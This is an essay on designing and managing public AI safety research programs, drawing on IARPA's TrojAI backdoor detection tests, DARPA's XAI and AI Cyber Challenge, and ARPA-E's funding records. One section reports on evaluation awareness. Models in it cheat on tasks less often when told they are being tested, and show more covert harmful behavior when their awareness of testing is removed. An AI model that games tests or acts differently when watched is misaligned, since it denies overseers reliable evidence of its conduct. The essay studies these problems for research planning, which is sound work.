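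In each round, NIST published a set of training models, labeled to show which ones it had tampered with. It kept a test set hidden, but teams could try a detector on it about every 12 hours. It usually kept a holdout set too, to check whether detectors scored as well on models that teams had not tuned them for. The first round had 1,000 training models and 100 models in each hidden set. NIST later published far fewer training models, sometimes one clean and one tampered, because a real buyer would have few examples to learn from.

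The original score was cross-entropy. A detector outputs the probability that a model has been tampered with, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct answer. A detector that always outputs 50% scores 0.69. Assigning 90% to the correct answer scores 0.11, and assigning it 10% scores 2.30. IARPA set the target for early rounds at 0.345, half the score for guessing.

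This measure penalized confident mistakes so heavily that teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities. They learned to cap them, for example at 95%, which improved the score without finding any more tampered models. The program eventually switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen tampered model above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

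Repair needed a different metric, which the testers called fidelity. They multiplied the share of the planted behavior that a repair removed by the share of the model's normal ability that it kept. A repair that halves the trigger's success rate and keeps 90% of the ability scores 0.45. In a results table for one language-model round, the best score was 0.52, only slightly above the 0.45 scored by NIST's sample program, which was given to every team as a template and not designed to win.

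### What TrojAI found

Two kinds of detector emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is quick and works well on small models when clean and tampered examples are available for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the planted behavior. It takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

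Neither carried over well. Techniques that worked on images often failed on text, and teams had to do significant new work for each kind of AI. One simple weight-analysis method scored 0.95 on a text round and 0.75 on object detection. It could fail even within one field, scoring 0.99 on the first malware round but only 0.72 on the third. NIST also ran early entries on the models from other image rounds. No detector submitted for the third round did well on the fourth, although some teams' later entries did better across rounds.

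A follow-up experiment on language models had more worrying results. The best detectors from four teams had each scored a perfect 1.0 on a round in which every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models whose triggers worked less often, their scores varied widely, and the worst fell roughly to the level of guessing. The sample was small, and scores dropped only slightly in a similar experiment on an earlier text round. But less reliable triggers still matter, because an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time.

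The way the testers planted the behavior also affected the scores. They trained many of the smaller models from scratch, but doing so with language models cost too much, so they gave existing ones extra training. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this makes detection significantly easier for methods that can compare a model with the original. In one language-model round, a tampered model given the word "mercury" would complete its own trigger phrase with "laboratory thermometer", because the extra training had made it memorize the phrase. The testers had to find a subtler method. This supports the doubt about whether planted behavior can stand in for behavior that nobody planted.

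The program learned that models can pick up shortcuts nobody planted, such as linking cows with grassy backgrounds, and that attackers can exploit these much like planted triggers. These natural flaws make the metric less certain, because a detector that flags one counts as wrong even though it has found a real weakness. Detectors also raised false alarms on models that were merely inaccurate, which was a major problem throughout the program.

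The report calls large language models an unsolved security challenge and judges the traditional detection methods obsolete and too expensive to run on them. It also concludes that nobody can yet remove a planted behavior and be certain it is gone. Reese told AFCEA, a military communications association, that the program had produced a little more than 150 publications. Its public collection of models remains in use. But the tests IARPA paid for showed in some detail that the program had not produced a detector that a buyer of a modern language model could rely on.

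### Why a good score may not be a useful tool

Suppose a detector catches 90% of tampered models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a test set where half the models are tampered, as in TrojAI, 90% of the models it flags really are tampered. Now suppose a company that hosts models for others to download uses it on 100,000 of them, and an attacker has tampered with one in 1,000:

- There are 100 tampered models, and the detector flags 90 of them.
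- There are 99,900 clean models, and it flags 9,990 of them.
- It therefore flags 10,080 models, and 90 ÷ 10,080 is 0.9%.

The company would investigate more than 10,000 models to find 90. The detector is no worse than before, but clean models are so much more common that even a small share of them outnumbers the tampered ones. ROC-AUC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare tampering is. Even if the detector met the third-year target in the illustration above, 75% detection with 1% false alarms, only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

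The same detector could still help an investigator. If other evidence suggests a one-in-ten chance that someone tampered with a model, a flag raises that chance to one in two. Before choosing the target, the manager therefore has to decide how people will use the tool. Screening thousands of models requires an extremely low false alarm rate, but a higher rate is acceptable for checking a few suspect models.

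Measuring a very low false alarm rate also takes many models. To be 95% confident that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one clean model in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 clean models and no false alarms. TrojAI's largest test set had 504 models, and one of its language-model rounds had 12. If half of those 12 were clean and a detector flagged none of the clean ones, its true false alarm rate could still be almost 40%. For the largest models, a manager may have to accept that nobody can establish whether a detector is good enough for screening, and limit the goal to investigation.

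### XAI, and what counts as an explanation

TrojAI's testers knew which models they had tampered with, but DARPA's Explainable AI program (XAI) had no such known answers to test against. DARPA launched XAI in 2016, and research ran from 2017 to 2021. According to *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019), the program aimed to produce models that were easier to explain but still performed well, and to give users an explanation of individual decisions and a sense of how the system would behave in future.

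Performance is easy to score, but people disagree about what makes an explanation good. A good explanation might be one that users like, or one that helps them predict what the system will do next, do a job better with the system's help, or know when to distrust it. DARPA planned to measure all of these, but the results can conflict. For example, a fluent explanation of a wrong answer may please users and also lead them to accept the answer.

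DARPA paid one team to work on the psychology of explanation, including how to test explanations, while other teams built the systems to be tested. That team's literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), includes a chapter on testing such systems with human participants, but by then the other teams had been building for about two years. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) calls the turn toward metrics for explanations a milestone in the field and credits it to work published in 2021, the year the program finished.

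David Gunning, who created the program, and three colleagues reviewed it in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (2021). They report that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. Explanations that took too much effort to interpret could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and the measured benefit could change as people got used to a system. These findings are useful, but they come from separate experiments on different tasks, so unlike ACE's scores, they don't show which team's method was best. Gunning and his colleagues were also judging a program they had run or evaluated.

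One of the teams, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), was franker about the difficulties in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*. They found that explanations had to fit each situation closely and that many apparently strong AI agents were too brittle to explain. Their human subjects formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of the AI that were often hard to correct. These people would still have scored well on a survey that asked whether they understood the system.

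Interpretability has the same problem. A manager could ask people to predict what a model will do on new inputs, giving only some of them the explanation, and compare the two groups' accuracy. This would give every team the same test and a control group, though it wouldn't settle what understanding is. If researchers can't agree on a test like this, the agency should spend a year working out how to measure understanding before it funds anyone to build.

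### Teams that work for the score

TrojAI's capped probabilities were a mild case of a general problem. Once money and reputation depend on a metric, people find ways to raise it that don't serve the goal. They need not be dishonest, since a team with a deadline will naturally focus on whatever the manager measures.

Hidden test sets are the usual remedy, but a team that submits repeatedly learns a little about the hidden models from each score. NIST's limit on submissions slowed this down, and the holdout set could reveal it. After the first round, *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), NIST's message to the teams, reported that several had also met the target on the holdout set. In the later rounds that the testers examined for this problem, detectors often did better on the published training models than on hidden ones, but not much better on the test set than on the holdout set. The teams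 had overfitted to the published models but had not learned much about the hidden ones from their scores.

A holdout set cannot reveal that a detector works only on the testers' own style of tampering, because the same people built both sets. Testers can reduce this problem by changing the tampering between rounds and running old entries on the new models, as NIST did. Hiring a second group to build the final test would help more. Both remedies cost money, and changing the test every year makes it harder to tell whether the performers have improved.

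A manager can also score several metrics at once, so that a trick that raises one score lowers another. For example, wiping a model's memory removes the trigger but lowers the fidelity score, because it destroys the model's ability. With many metrics, though, every team can claim to lead on something.

A fixed target may do less harm than a ranking. NIST noticed that once a team had met a round's target, it tended to try more experimental techniques, which usually scored worse. A program that rewarded only first place would have discouraged this experimentation. Unlike an automatic rule, an ARPA-style manager can also keep funding a team that has a poor score but an interesting method, though the same discretion lets the manager make excuses for a favorite team.

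### When the model recognizes the test

In TrojAI, the performers might have tried to game the tests, but the models could not, because they were mostly small and none could tell that it was being tested. Alignment tests on current models lack that protection. A capable model may notice that a situation looks artificial and behave differently, in which case the test measures how the model acts when it thinks it is being watched.

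*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's pre-release testing that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. AISI's shorter account, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), includes a test in which a model considered in nearly every run whether it was being evaluated.

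Noticing a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, although one would expect models on their best behavior to do better. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation did change the results, and a false description of that purpose moved them substantially in the opposite direction from a true one. The models seemed to be guessing what the tester wanted, often wrongly.

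A small experiment on a newer model found the more familiar pattern, in which a model behaves better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post that its author calls very tentative, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, and in 7% when the instructions began with a sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Since the error in alignment scores can go in either direction and change from one version to the next, a manager can't correct for it by lowering every score by a fixed amount.

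Developers often publish how frequently a model notices a test but not how much noticing changes its behavior. In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic's reviewers judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed. A public program could require performers to run every alignment test under several descriptions of its purpose and report how much the results vary. However, a capable model may not believe the descriptions.

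OpenAI has tried to make the test look like ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the company's researchers take real conversations from a recent model, remove identifying details, and have the new model answer instead. This gives the new model far fewer signs that it is being tested, and should also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. But only a company with many users has such conversations, so an independent test team would need an agreement with a lab. Replaying ordinary use will also rarely produce the extreme situations that alignment researchers worry about most, such as a model having a real chance to disable its own monitoring.

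Researchers can also intervene inside the model, as they did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that covert harmful behavior rises when researchers remove a model's awareness of being tested and falls when they add it. He warned that every remedy risks hiding the awareness without making it rarer. For example, training a model not to mention that it suspects a test would make the transcripts look better without removing the suspicion.

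A program can avoid part of the problem by using tests that don't depend on the model's cooperation. Weight analysis never runs the model, so the model can't recognize that it is being tested. But it was also the approach whose results in TrojAI got worse as the models got larger. A manager building an alignment program on weight analysis would have to measure that decline first, with a target for each step up in model size.

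## Choosing the teams and the way to pay them

Once a program has a goal and a way to test for it, the manager looks for the set of teams that gives the program the best chance of reaching that goal, rather than funding proposals in order of their scores. This can mean rejecting a strong proposal because two others already cover the same idea.

### From workshop to award

The program manager starts looking for teams before the agency invites proposals. At workshops, the manager learns who works on the problem and which approaches they distrust, and researchers who might form a team meet each other. The manager then publishes a call for proposals with the goal, the metrics and the money available.

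ARPA-E usually asks first for a concept paper, a brief summary of the idea. Outside experts review it, and the agency encourages some applicants to write a full proposal. Two to four experts usually score each full proposal from 1 to 5 on its likely impact, its technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. Applicants can reply to the comments, which helps if a reviewer has misunderstood something. The program director reads all of this and recommends a set of projects to the agency's director, who nearly always agrees.

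ARPA-E received 10,227 concept papers up to the end of 2015 and selected about 5% of applicants, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). It encouraged 19% of applicants to submit a full application and chose 24% of the 2,335 full applications it received. The success rate was 11% in programs with a specific goal and 2% in open calls, where people could propose almost anything about energy. Asking for a concept paper first saves most unsuccessful applicants from writing a full application.

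DARPA's offices also keep general calls open for ideas that fit no current program. The Defense Sciences Office excludes research that would mainly make small improvements to existing practice, and suggests that applicants discuss their ideas with a program manager. The 2026 call from the Information Processing Techniques Office, which covers computing, lists reducing "risks of misalignment of machine actions and human interests" among its aims. An alignment researcher can therefore approach the agency without waiting for an alignment program.

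*The DARPA Model*, a collection of essays on the agency, describes its habit of funding several competing ideas and learning which ones work. ARPA-E does the same. Its BEEST program, on batteries for electric cars, aimed for a cost of $250 per kilowatt-hour when a typical lithium-ion system cost $800 to $1,200. It spent $35m on ten teams, whose approaches included new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium. Unlike an outside reviewer, who sees only a few proposals, the director can tell whether a proposal is the program's only alternative to lithium.

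The manager of a program on detecting hidden behavior in AI models might fund two teams that analyze weights, two that search for triggers, and one with a method nobody has tried. If the program also needs parts that work together, such as a detector and a tool for repairing the models it flags, the manager has to find a team for each.

### A long shot against a safe bet

Suppose two proposals cost the same. Proposal A has a 90% chance of a result worth 1, and proposal B has a 10% chance of a result worth 20. The average values are:

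- A: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- B: 0.1 × 20 = 2.0

B is worth more than twice as much on average, although it will probably produce nothing.

A cautious panel would still choose A. Three reviewers might each give A a 4, while two of them give B a 5 and the third, who thinks B can't work, gives it a 1. A would then average 4 and B 3.7.

B looks better still when the manager can fund many projects like it. Ten independent long shots have a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and together they are worth 20 on average, compared with 9 for ten safe projects. Being able to stop projects early helps even more. If a test can identify the failures after a quarter of the money is spent, a long shot costs on average about a third of its full budget (0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.325). The manager could then start about thirty projects with the money for ten full ones, which would raise the chance of at least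 one success to 96%.

The reasoning depends on the estimates, and nobody knows that B's chance is 10%. If it is below 4.5%, A is the better choice. Few people can tell a 4% chance from a 10% chance when nobody has tried the idea before. A manager who picks the proposals with the highest estimates will also tend to pick the ones that somebody has overestimated.

It also fails if the long shots depend on the same assumption. Ten detectors that work only if planted behavior resembles unplanted behavior may all fail together, and then the chance of any success is closer to 10% than to 65%. The odds are worse when a program needs every part to work. Three parts with a 90% chance each will all succeed 73% of the time, but three long shots with a 10% chance each will all succeed only 0.1% of the time. Strategic Computing had this problem in the 1980s because each layer of its pyramid relied on the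 others.

Finally, a failed project may do harm, although the example counts it as worth nothing. A faulty detector, for instance, could lead a lab to release a dangerous model. If each failure of B does harm worth 2, B's average value falls to 0.2 (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 2), well below A's. Long shots therefore make more sense in early research, where a failure costs only money, than for a tool that people will rely on.

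### What ARPA-E's directors chose

Most of the evidence on how managers use this freedom comes from ARPA-E's internal records. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied 1,216 full proposals to its focused programs from 2009 to 2015. To estimate which projects a panel would have chosen, they took the proposals with the highest average scores in each program, as many as the program had actually selected. They called a project "promoted" if the director had chosen it from outside this group.

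Of the 165 projects in the sample that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% were promoted. The figure would have been closer to 69% if directors had ignored the scores completely, so they gave the scores some weight. An extra point on the average score raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, less than half the effect it would have had under a strict ranking.

Directors seemed to look for proposals that at least one reviewer strongly favored. When Goldstein and Kearney considered each proposal's highest and lowest scores together, a high top score made selection more likely and a low bottom score made no difference. Proposals that reviewers called "creative" were also selected more often than their scores predicted, but this may be chance, since only 2% of reviews used the word and the researchers tested 15 words. Directors also differed in how often they chose against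 the ranking. The National Academies found that the share of projects chosen this way ranged from about 30% in one program to 91% in another.

The 165 projects had cost $393m. Of the projects, 45% had led to a publication, 42% to a patent application and 32% to some sign of market interest, such as private investment or a new company. Promoted projects did about as well as the others in 13 of 15 comparisons. In the other two, projects promoted despite a low minimum score were 14 percentage points less likely to produce a patent application and 11 percentage points less likely to produce any of the three results. The critical reviewers may have been right about these projects, but one or two gaps like this could easily appear by chance in 15 comparisons.

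These results are weak evidence that discretion does no harm, and they don't yet show that it helps. With so few projects, the true difference in patent applications between promoted projects and the rest could be anything from 20 points worse to 25 points better. Nobody knows how the proposals that directors passed over would have performed. The longest-running projects had started only six years earlier, and the case for funding long shots depends on rare successes that may take decades. The study came out of consulting work for the National Academies, and Kearney is an investor with a firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded.

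Research on other funders suggests that reviewers are both informative and biased. The National Academies cite a study by Li and Agha of grants from the National Institutes of Health, in which projects with scores one standard deviation worse earned 15% fewer citations. They also cite an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, in which evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to those close to their own expertise. This is a reason to collect reviews, as ARPA-E does, but let someone overrule them. Agencies that have to keep a panel can still allow some overruling through "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer rescue a proposal that the others would reject. IFP, an American think tank, recommends trying them.

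### When the manager used to work there

A manager with this much freedom can also favor friends. *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation* (Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy, 2025) tests for this using DARPA's payments from 2012 to 2019, obtained through freedom-of-information requests, and the managers' careers, pieced together from official biographies and LinkedIn. Each of its 8,139 records covers one organization's funding for one project under one manager in one year. The paper calls an organization connected if the manager had worked or studied there, which was true of 37% of the records.

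Connected organizations received 28% more money a year for each project, or 27% more after the researchers adjusted for past patents and past DARPA funding. With the same adjustments, they also applied for roughly 9% more patents over the next three years, and 5% more in the project's own industry. The draft also has much larger figures, but most of them aren't adjusted for past patents or cover a longer period.

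Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that managers know things about their former colleagues that don't show up in a track record. They argue that if managers were simply doing favors, connected organizations would do worse than others, but these organizations did better. The advantage was clearest among private firms, which outsiders know least about, and disappeared among the 20 largest recipients, which took about half of DARPA's money. Organizations that gained a connection partway through a project, because a former employee had arrived at DARPA to run a different one, did no better than others on the project already under way. This suggests that the manager's knowledge matters, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizable benefit from the new connection.

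A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that connected organizations had 27% more money, which should lead to more patents anyway. A 5% to 9% increase in patents is not obviously a good return on that money.

Patents are also a poor measure here. The researchers counted patents by organization rather than by project, and the average organization in the sample had applied for 654. They matched patents to projects only approximately, by industry code. Some military inventions stay secret. A successful AI safety program would mostly produce papers, code and tests, which people seldom patent. As a check, the researchers looked at later military contracts. Connected organizations won 11% to 26% more of them, but the contracts were no larger once the researchers allowed for past performance.

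The definition of a connection causes a further problem. Once an organization had received money from a connected manager, the researchers counted its later projects as connected too, whoever managed them. Some "connected" awards were therefore made by managers who had no tie to the recipient that could have led them to favor it.

The September 2025 draft is marked preliminary and needs checking, because one of its main tables has identical figures for patents and citations, which can't both be right. Ebrahimi's website lists it as a working paper and shows no later version. For now, the study is a reason to take the manager's knowledge seriously and to record every connection, but it doesn't show that favoritism is rare.

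### Six ways to pay

A manager who wants to redirect the work later needs an agreement that allows it. ARPA-E mostly uses cooperative agreements, which resemble grants except that the agency takes part in the work. It pays national laboratories through contracts. Both ARPA-E and DARPA can also use agreements called "other transactions", for example to fund a prototype.

| Way to pay | What the money buys | Good for | Main drawback |
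|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Work toward an aim the researcher proposed | Theory and exploration | Hard to redirect |
| Contract | A specified product or service | Building and running tests | Changes need renegotiation |
| Cooperative agreement | Research that the agency helps to steer | Most ARPA-style projects | Takes a lot of the manager's time |
| Other transaction | Whatever the two sides agree | Companies that refuse standard terms | Both sides need good lawyers |
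| Seed award | A short trial of an idea | Newcomers and untested methods | Too small to prove much |
| Prize | A result | Goals with a clear test | Entrants pay their own costs first |

One program can use all six. In a program on detecting hidden behavior, the manager could hire the independent test team by contract and pay the detector teams through cooperative agreements. A frontier lab that lends its models would probably want special terms on secrecy, so it would get an "other transaction" agreement. A mathematician studying the theoretical limits of detectors would get a grant. The manager could also spend £2m on twenty ideas at £100,000 each, instead of on one project, and then give larger awards to the best two or three. At the end, once the test is reliable, the manager could offer a prize open to anyone with a better detector.

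### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's largest recent prize contest in AI was the AI Cyber Challenge, which it ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the American health research agency. Entrants had to build a system that finds and repairs security flaws in open-source software without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyzed the contest in *SoK*, using the organizers' data and the finalists' code. Several of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, so their analysis is not fully independent.

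Forty-two teams entered. At the semifinal in August 2024, the top seven each won $2m and a place in the final (DARPA, 2024). The $2m could also fund another year's work, which removed much of the usual drawback of a prize.

The final took place in the summer of 2025 and lasted about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 in language model credits. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper on its system, the competing systems could access the internet only to use approved AI models and to download what was needed to build them. Finalists also had to publish their code.

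The organizers planted 63 flaws in real programs such as curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, which inspects network traffic. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, so that a language model couldn't recognize them from its training data. A system could earn points in four ways:

- Up to 2 points for an input that triggers a flaw, which proves that the flaw exists.
- Up to 6 points for a repair that keeps the program working.
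- Up to 1 point for judging correctly whether a warning from another tool was real.
- Up to 7 points for linking all the evidence about one flaw, or a loss of up to 7 for linking it wrongly.

Late answers earned as little as half the points of immediate ones. A team also lost points if too many of its answers were wrong. The penalty was negligible at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50% and 13% at 40%, so teams could experiment a little but couldn't gain by guessing. The organizers based these values on how much time each answer would save or waste for a software developer. A manager designing an AI safety contest could base them on a regulator's time instead.

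| Team | Final score | Prize in the final |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $4m |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $3m |
| Theori | 210.7 | $1.5m |
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | none |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | none |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | none |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | none |

Together the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal they had found 37% and repaired 25%. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first put the number of planted flaws at 70 and later corrected it, so older accounts give lower percentages.

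The scores don't reliably show which team had the best ideas. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to how stable the systems were. Trail of Bits and Theori did well early on but stalled, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its points for repairs because of a bug in its software. Even the winner, Team Atlanta, failed on every challenge from one project without noticing. It wrote afterwards that the contest demanded extreme engineering reliability as well as new methods. Theori would have come second without the accuracy penalty, which cost it $1.5m in prize money.

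This doesn't make the contest a failure, because a security tool that crashes is useless. But a manager who wants to know which method works best should examine each method separately, as the researchers later did, rather than rely on the final ranking.

DARPA emphasized a cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of each successful answer, and several answers could concern the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models in the final, including $82,000 on the models. The total was about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found. It leaves out two years of salaries, the organizers' work, and $22.5m in prizes for the semifinal and final. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4m for teams that put the technology into software used in critical infrastructure.

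A prize doesn't save the manager much work either. More than 100 organizations took part in the project, and the organizers needed the semifinal and three unscored practice rounds to get the rules right. In the semifinal, a system had to find a flaw before it could earn points for repairing it, which penalized teams that were better at repairing flaws than finding them. The final tested each repair against every team's findings. A manager who uses a prize gives up some discretion over who wins, so the rules matter a lot.

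### Scaling Trust and its Arena

ARIA's Scaling Trust program combines a contest with ordinary awards. It has nearly £50m to develop ways for AI agents, software that acts on a person's behalf, to deal with each other securely. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven projects that build open-source tools, including one that hides a watermark in a robot's movements. Two more teams work on theory, one of them on models that learn to produce a checkable proof with each answer. The tools and agents will then compete in ARIA's Arena, where they face open-ended tasks and opponents trying to defeat them.

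ARIA pays for the research up front, so a university group can take part without risking its own money on winning. The program also has a rolling call that awards new grants every quarter to fill gaps the existing projects reveal. This suits a field in which AI time horizons may double from one quarter to the next. Scoring is probably the weak point. Planted flaws are easy to count, but judges may disagree about who did best on an open-ended task. Before the results matter, ARIA should publish how it will settle such disagreements.

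### Choosing teams for AI safety

ARPA-E's focused programs accepted about one applicant in nine. At that rate, a program would need more than 70 applications to choose eight teams, and a narrow alignment problem may attract far fewer serious ones. Safety programs therefore need to work harder to bring in applicants, through workshops with people from cryptography or software verification, seed awards for newcomers, and calls for proposals that reopen every few months.

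Outside reviewers are just as scarce, and many will be the applicants' competitors or collaborators. A manager should probably ask for reviews from neighboring fields as well, and give more weight to the reasons in a review than to the score. The research on ARPA-E suggests looking closely at any proposal that one reviewer champions.

Applicants will often know the manager. When an ARPA-E program director has a conflict of interest, another director handles the review of that proposal and manages the project if it wins. An AI safety program should copy this rule. The dispute over Matt Clifford's job at Anthropic showed that outsiders will take little on trust, so the program should also keep the reviewers' scores, record every tie between a manager and an applicant, and publish how often managers overruled reviewers in favor of applicants they knew.

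In each round, the agency could also fund one or two proposals that reviewers ranked highly and the manager rejected. The ARPA-E study would have been much more informative if ARPA-E had done this. After several programs, the agency would know whether its managers choose better than a ranking would. Some of the money would go to projects the manager doesn't believe in, but reviewers would have ranked them highly.

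Many safety researchers need computing power more than salaries, and an agency can supply it directly. In the AI Cyber Challenge final, the seven teams spent only about 38% of their combined $945,000 in allowances, partly because some systems had crashed. A program that pools its computing and allocates it every quarter can give what one team leaves unused to another that has just found something worth scaling up. The manager can also benefit when prices fall, instead of fixing a budget for three years.

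AI companies may donate computing. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in credits for the final. This was fairly harmless because DARPA was testing the teams' systems, not ranking the companies. A program that tests whether those companies' models have hidden behavior should pay for its own access, or accept credits only on terms that give the donor no say over the tests or the publication of results.

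## Managing projects and stopping them

A program that funds long shots has to identify failing projects before spending most of their budgets. ARPA-style agencies do this with milestones, which are results a team promises to produce by a certain date, and with a few go/no-go decision points, where the manager can end the project.

### The quarterly routine

After ARPA-E chooses a project, the team and the program director negotiate a budget, a timetable and a list of technical milestones before the research starts. Awards averaged $2.3m in the agency's first six years, and planned project lengths ranged from six months to four years, according to the National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, a chapter of their 2017 assessment.

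A clause in ARPA-E's awards, which the contract database Law Insider reproduces, lets the agency decide how often and where to hold review meetings. At each meeting, the team has to compare its technical progress with the milestones and its spending with the budget.

Reviews take place at least every quarter, and directors also visit the teams. A visit can reveal what a written report leaves out, such as that the lead researcher now spends most of the week on something else. Meetings where performers present to one another also help, because rival teams know which claims to doubt. In a program on hidden behavior in AI models, for example, one team might report that its detector catches 80% of tampered models, and a competitor might point out that all of those models started from the same original, so the result may not hold for others.

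For a team building such a detector, the first year's milestones might look like this:

| Quarter | Milestone | If the team misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the best existing detector on the practice models and report its score | Find out whether the problem is staff, computing or the models |
| 2 | Deliver a detector that runs unattended on the test team's machines | Move the date once, and offer help from an engineer |
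| 3 | Catch 40% of tampered models in the hidden test set, with 5% false alarms | Agree on a change of method and warn the team about the next decision |
| 4 | Catch 60%, with 5% false alarms (go/no-go) | End the project, unless the manager can justify an exception in writing |

Only the fourth milestone can end the project. The others give the manager early warning and the team a chance to recover.

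At ARPA-E, program directors rate each of their projects every quarter. A project is green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed a go/no-go milestone and may not recover. When a team misses a milestone, the director first talks with the team about what it has learned. If the target was too ambitious, the director may lower, postpone or drop it. If a team meets its milestones easily, the director may make the later ones harder. Directors also suggest new staff, subcontractors or technical approaches. The National Academies note that the law that set up ARPA-E requires directors to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations.

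### What stopping buys

Suppose a program funds five teams at £1m a year each for three years, at a total cost of £15m. After the first year the manager stops funding three of them. Each had £2m still to come, so the decision frees £6m. The manager could use it to raise the two remaining teams from £1m to £2.5m a year each, or to fund three new teams on a different idea for two years.

The manager could instead have picked two teams at the start. Trying all five for a year costs £3m more, and whether that is worth the money depends on how well the first-year test predicts which method will work. Suppose exactly one of the five methods will work and nobody knows which. Two teams picked at random include the right one 40% of the time. If the test places the right method among the best two 80% of the time, the extra £3m doubles the program's chance of success. If the test can't predict which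 method will work, the chance is still 40% and the £3m is wasted.

Economists call this flexibility a real option, meaning the right to expand, delay or abandon a project later. Azoulay and colleagues cite research showing that flexibility matters more when a project's payoff is more uncertain.

In practice the manager recovers less than £6m, because university teams hire people on fixed contracts and closing a project costs money. If each closure costs £200,000, three closures leave £5.4m. The agreement should state the notice period and the closing payment from the beginning. To end a project at month 12, the manager needs test results by about month 10, so the team has less than a year to show what it can do.

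Budget rules also affect how an agency stops projects. DARPA funds its projects year by year. ARPA-E sets aside a project's full cost in its first year, because Congress might give the agency nothing the next year. This protects teams from political budget cuts, but to end a project early, ARPA-E has to take back money it has already committed.

### What ARPA-E did with projects that fell behind

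In *Know when to fold ‘em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used ARPA-E's internal records to study how staff managed projects after funding them. Staff could abandon a project, cut its budget or timetable, or expand either one. They made changes often, especially to timetables, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that staff cut produced fewer short-term research outputs than projects that ended up about the same size without a cut.

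Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management lets an agency take more risk when it chooses projects, because it can limit the losses later. The result fits the idea that directors recognized weak projects. But ending a project early may itself have reduced its output, since a team that planned three years of work and lost the last one will have less to publish than a team that planned for two. The comparison also can't show whether the money did more good where it went next.

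The two researchers had already analyzed ARPA-E's records for a National Academies assessment, which reports that directors ended only 25 of 440 projects early, or about 6%. The assessment calls all 440 completed, but it also says that only 234 had finished by the end of 2015, so the share among finished projects may be closer to 11%.

Directors rated projects green in 55% of quarters, yellow in 38% and red in 7%. Most projects (61%) never had a red quarter. Ratings also tended to persist:

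| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

All but three of the terminated projects were rated red at the end, but ARPA-E had no rule that ended projects automatically. A rule ending every project after two red quarters in a row would have ended two-thirds of the projects that turned red. If a project's prospects depended only on its latest rating, about a third of the projects ended under that rule would otherwise have moved up to yellow or green in the next quarter. The National Academies defend the directors' discretion with the example of a lead researcher who falls ill for a few months, which would turn a good project red for reasons unrelated to the technology.

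Some of those recoveries may not have been real, because a red project's rating can also improve when the director removes the milestone it missed. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and for 17% this happened in at least a quarter of their reporting periods. These figures undercount milestone changes, since the database didn't reliably record a new date or target for an existing milestone. It also didn't record why a milestone changed, so nobody can tell from it how often directors were responding to a discovery and how often they were making a failure look like progress.

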